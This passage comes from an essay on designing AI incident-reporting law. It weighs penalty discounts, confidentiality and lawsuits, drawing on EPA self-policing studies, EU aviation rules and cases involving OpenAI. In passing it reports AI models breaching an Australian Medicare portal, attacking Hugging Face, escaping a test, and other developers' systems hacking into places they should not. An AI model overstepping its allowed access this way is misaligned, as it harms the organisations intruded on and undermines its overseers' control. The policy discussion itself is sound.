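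Nearly all of this improvement came from facilities with clean recent records, where accidental releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations or enforcement actions, they fell by 7%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Regulators seem to have noticed the difference, because they later inspected disclosing facilities with clean records 23% less often but did not detectably reduce inspections of those with poor records.

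These results don't prove that disclosure caused the improvement. A new manager might both report old violations and repair old tanks, and matching facilities on past records can't rule that out. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, so the data include only those they chose to record. Selective recording probably doesn't explain the improvement, since a company that has just promised to monitor itself is likely to record more accidents.

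Toffel and Short concluded in the published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that companies that reported themselves had improved their compliance and environmental performance. They also concluded that the lighter enforcement these companies received appeared to be warranted. But chemical plants that used the policy seem to have followed much the same trend in routine emissions as those that didn't.

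Regulators may also have rewarded the wrong companies in some programmes. *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007) studied hazardous waste and found, like Toffel and Short, that facilities that reported themselves were less likely to be inspected later, but in its data facilities with poor records gained more than those with good ones. A company with a serious hidden violation could therefore disclose a trivial one to receive fewer inspections, making the serious one harder to find. An AI authority could avoid this by reducing the fine for the incident a developer reports but checking the developer as often as before.

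### Protecting people as well as companies

The EPA's policy rewards companies, but the employee who first notices a problem may fear being blamed for it. European Union aviation law addresses that fear. Regulation 376/2014 requires people such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers to report specified safety events, and provides a voluntary channel for others.

The regulation follows a principle called just culture. Employers and authorities should not punish people for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but they can still punish gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) notes that the regulation also requires identifying details to be removed from reports. The paper takes the regulation as evidence that a law can require reporting without punishing the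 person who reports, and suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

The example shows that the two can coexist in one law, but not how many extra reports the protection produces. At an AI developer, this kind of protection would help most with the internal steps before a report. An engineer who set up a test incorrectly could tell a manager that a model had escaped from it without expecting to lose their job. But the company would still face the same lawsuits and publicity if it then told the authorities.

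Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects airlines, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose only two companies are developing a certain kind of model, and a state announces that it received three reports about such models last year. If one company filed only one of them, it knows the other filed two. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about such inferences and recommend publishing information in categories broad enough to contain many reports. With so few developers, the public might learn almost nothing from categories that broad.

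### When there is no fine to reduce

Kaplow and Shavell's scheme assumes that the state controls the penalty a company fears. An AI incident is often not an offence, even when a company can be punished for failing to report it. Companies may mostly fear lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, which an authority can't reduce by discounting a fine.

An offer to halve OpenAI's fine would have given it no reason to report its breach of the Australian Medicare portal. The breach broke no current law, and OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for it, according to HeadTopics. OpenAI did face public criticism, a parliamentary hearing and plans for a new regulator after it told Australia about the breach, which the government had not noticed.

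Waiving a fine might achieve little if fines are a small part of what reporting costs. In the earlier example, reporting an incident would cost the developer $50 million. Suppose $1 million of that is a fine for the conduct the report reveals, and the rest comes from lawsuits, lost customers and delays. If the state waives this fine for companies that report, the cost of reporting falls to $49 million. Being caught after staying silent would still cost $51 million, including California's maximum fine for not reporting. The break-even detection probability falls only from 98% to 96%.

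If the state could also protect the developer from $30 million in lawsuits, the break-even probability would fall to about 37%. But this would take away other people's right to sue, which an authority usually can't do without new legislation, and no law could stop customers from leaving.

Governments also can't sensibly promise that a report will never lead to new rules, because they collect reports partly to find out which rules they need. But fear of new rules may deter some developers less than others. Rules on containing models during tests, for example, would apply to every developer, so one that already had good containment might gain an advantage over its rivals.

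### Does suing over disclosures punish candour?

The lawsuit that California's Attorney General brought against OpenAI in November 2026 draws partly on the company's own disclosures, according to KPBS. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Other developers can use this admission to check their own monitoring, but it could also help a lawyer argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

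Developers could reasonably conclude from this that they should publish less. Suppose a lawsuit would cost a developer $100 million, and disclosing an incident raises the chance of one from 5% to 30%. Disclosure then adds $25 million to the developer's expected costs, far more than any saving from a reduced state fine. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, which is part of why OpenAI complains of being singled out. If a company had to pay more than its rivals because it disclosed more, those rivals would have a strong reason to disclose less.

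The opposing view is that developers should be liable for unsafe testing whether or not they disclose it. Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, saying companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". On this view, OpenAI's disclosures are evidence of what it did wrong, and using them in court doesn't penalise disclosure. If disclosure brought immunity, a developer could spend less on containment and avoid liability for any resulting accident by reporting it. The organisations whose systems OpenAI's models entered would also lose their claims without having agreed to give them up.

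Kaplow and Shavell's result supports Bonta's side against full immunity, but it also supports a large discount for a company that reveals something the authority would probably never have found. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face had announced it, and investigators might well have identified the company anyway. If the chance of that was 90%, OpenAI would deserve a discount of about 10% on any fine. Australia did not know that anyone had entered the Medicare portal. If the chance of discovery there was 5%, the discount should be about 95%. An authority can only guess at these probabilities, but it knows whether it had heard of an incident before the company reported it.

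An authority could waive most of its own fine in this way and still let victims claim compensation for their losses. Reporting would still cost the company some money, but the company would remain responsible for the harm.

Legislators could also limit how courts use a report. In the US, people who sue for damages after an air crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, but they can still prove the facts in other ways. Proving the facts would be harder for victims of an AI incident, because most of the evidence may be on the developer's computers. They might not know they had been harmed unless the developer also had to notify them.

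California's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about many other incidents, so it is not a clear case of a company being punished for candour. A court could penalise OpenAI for withholding information, for how it tested its models, or for neither. But developers could become more cautious before any ruling, because their lawyers can already see that a prosecutor has used a company's voluntary disclosures against it.

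### The protections in AI law so far

The European Commission has said that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that isn't sure whether an event qualifies can report it without conceding that it broke the law. But this statement doesn't guarantee a lower fine, or stop the Commission from investigating the facts in the report or a victim from suing over them.

California's confidential filing makes reporting less damaging to developers by limiting publicity, but the law doesn't guarantee lighter treatment to those that report. The state's emergency office can also share the reports with other state agencies.

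The arrangement could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents publicly. Bonta's lawsuit mentions incidents that OpenAI had voluntarily made public, and the confidentiality rule doesn't cover public statements. A cautious developer might respond by sending the state what the law requires and publishing nothing more. The authorities would then learn as much as before about reportable incidents, but the public would hear less about the many events that fall below the reporting threshold.

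Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside researchers who evaluate AI models. These would not reduce the consequences a developer faces for reporting its own incidents. But they could make staying silent riskier, because researchers who don't fear legal action are more likely to test a model and publish what they find.

Australia has come closest to proposing the discount that Kaplow and Shavell describe. The review that followed the Medicare breach recommended requiring companies to report AI breaches and other harms within a fixed time, and HeadTopics says that companies reporting on time are expected to receive "some protection from penalties". If parliament also creates the proposed offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model, companies will have more to fear from reporting, but the state will be able to reduce the penalty for those that report themselves.

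The size of the reduction would then matter. Suppose the new offence carried a $10 million fine and a hidden breach had a 10% chance of being discovered. With a 30% discount, a company would pay $7 million if it reported, compared with an expected $1 million if it stayed silent. The discount would have to be at least 90% for the fine alone to give the company a reason to report, unless Australia also imposed a large separate penalty for concealment.

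The deadline would matter too. Under a 15-day limit like California's, OpenAI would have received no protection for its email about the Medicare breach, which it sent 29 days after its security team recorded the incident. If all protection ends on the day of the deadline, a company that misses it has little reason to report. Protection that shrinks each day would still give the company a reason to report after the deadline.
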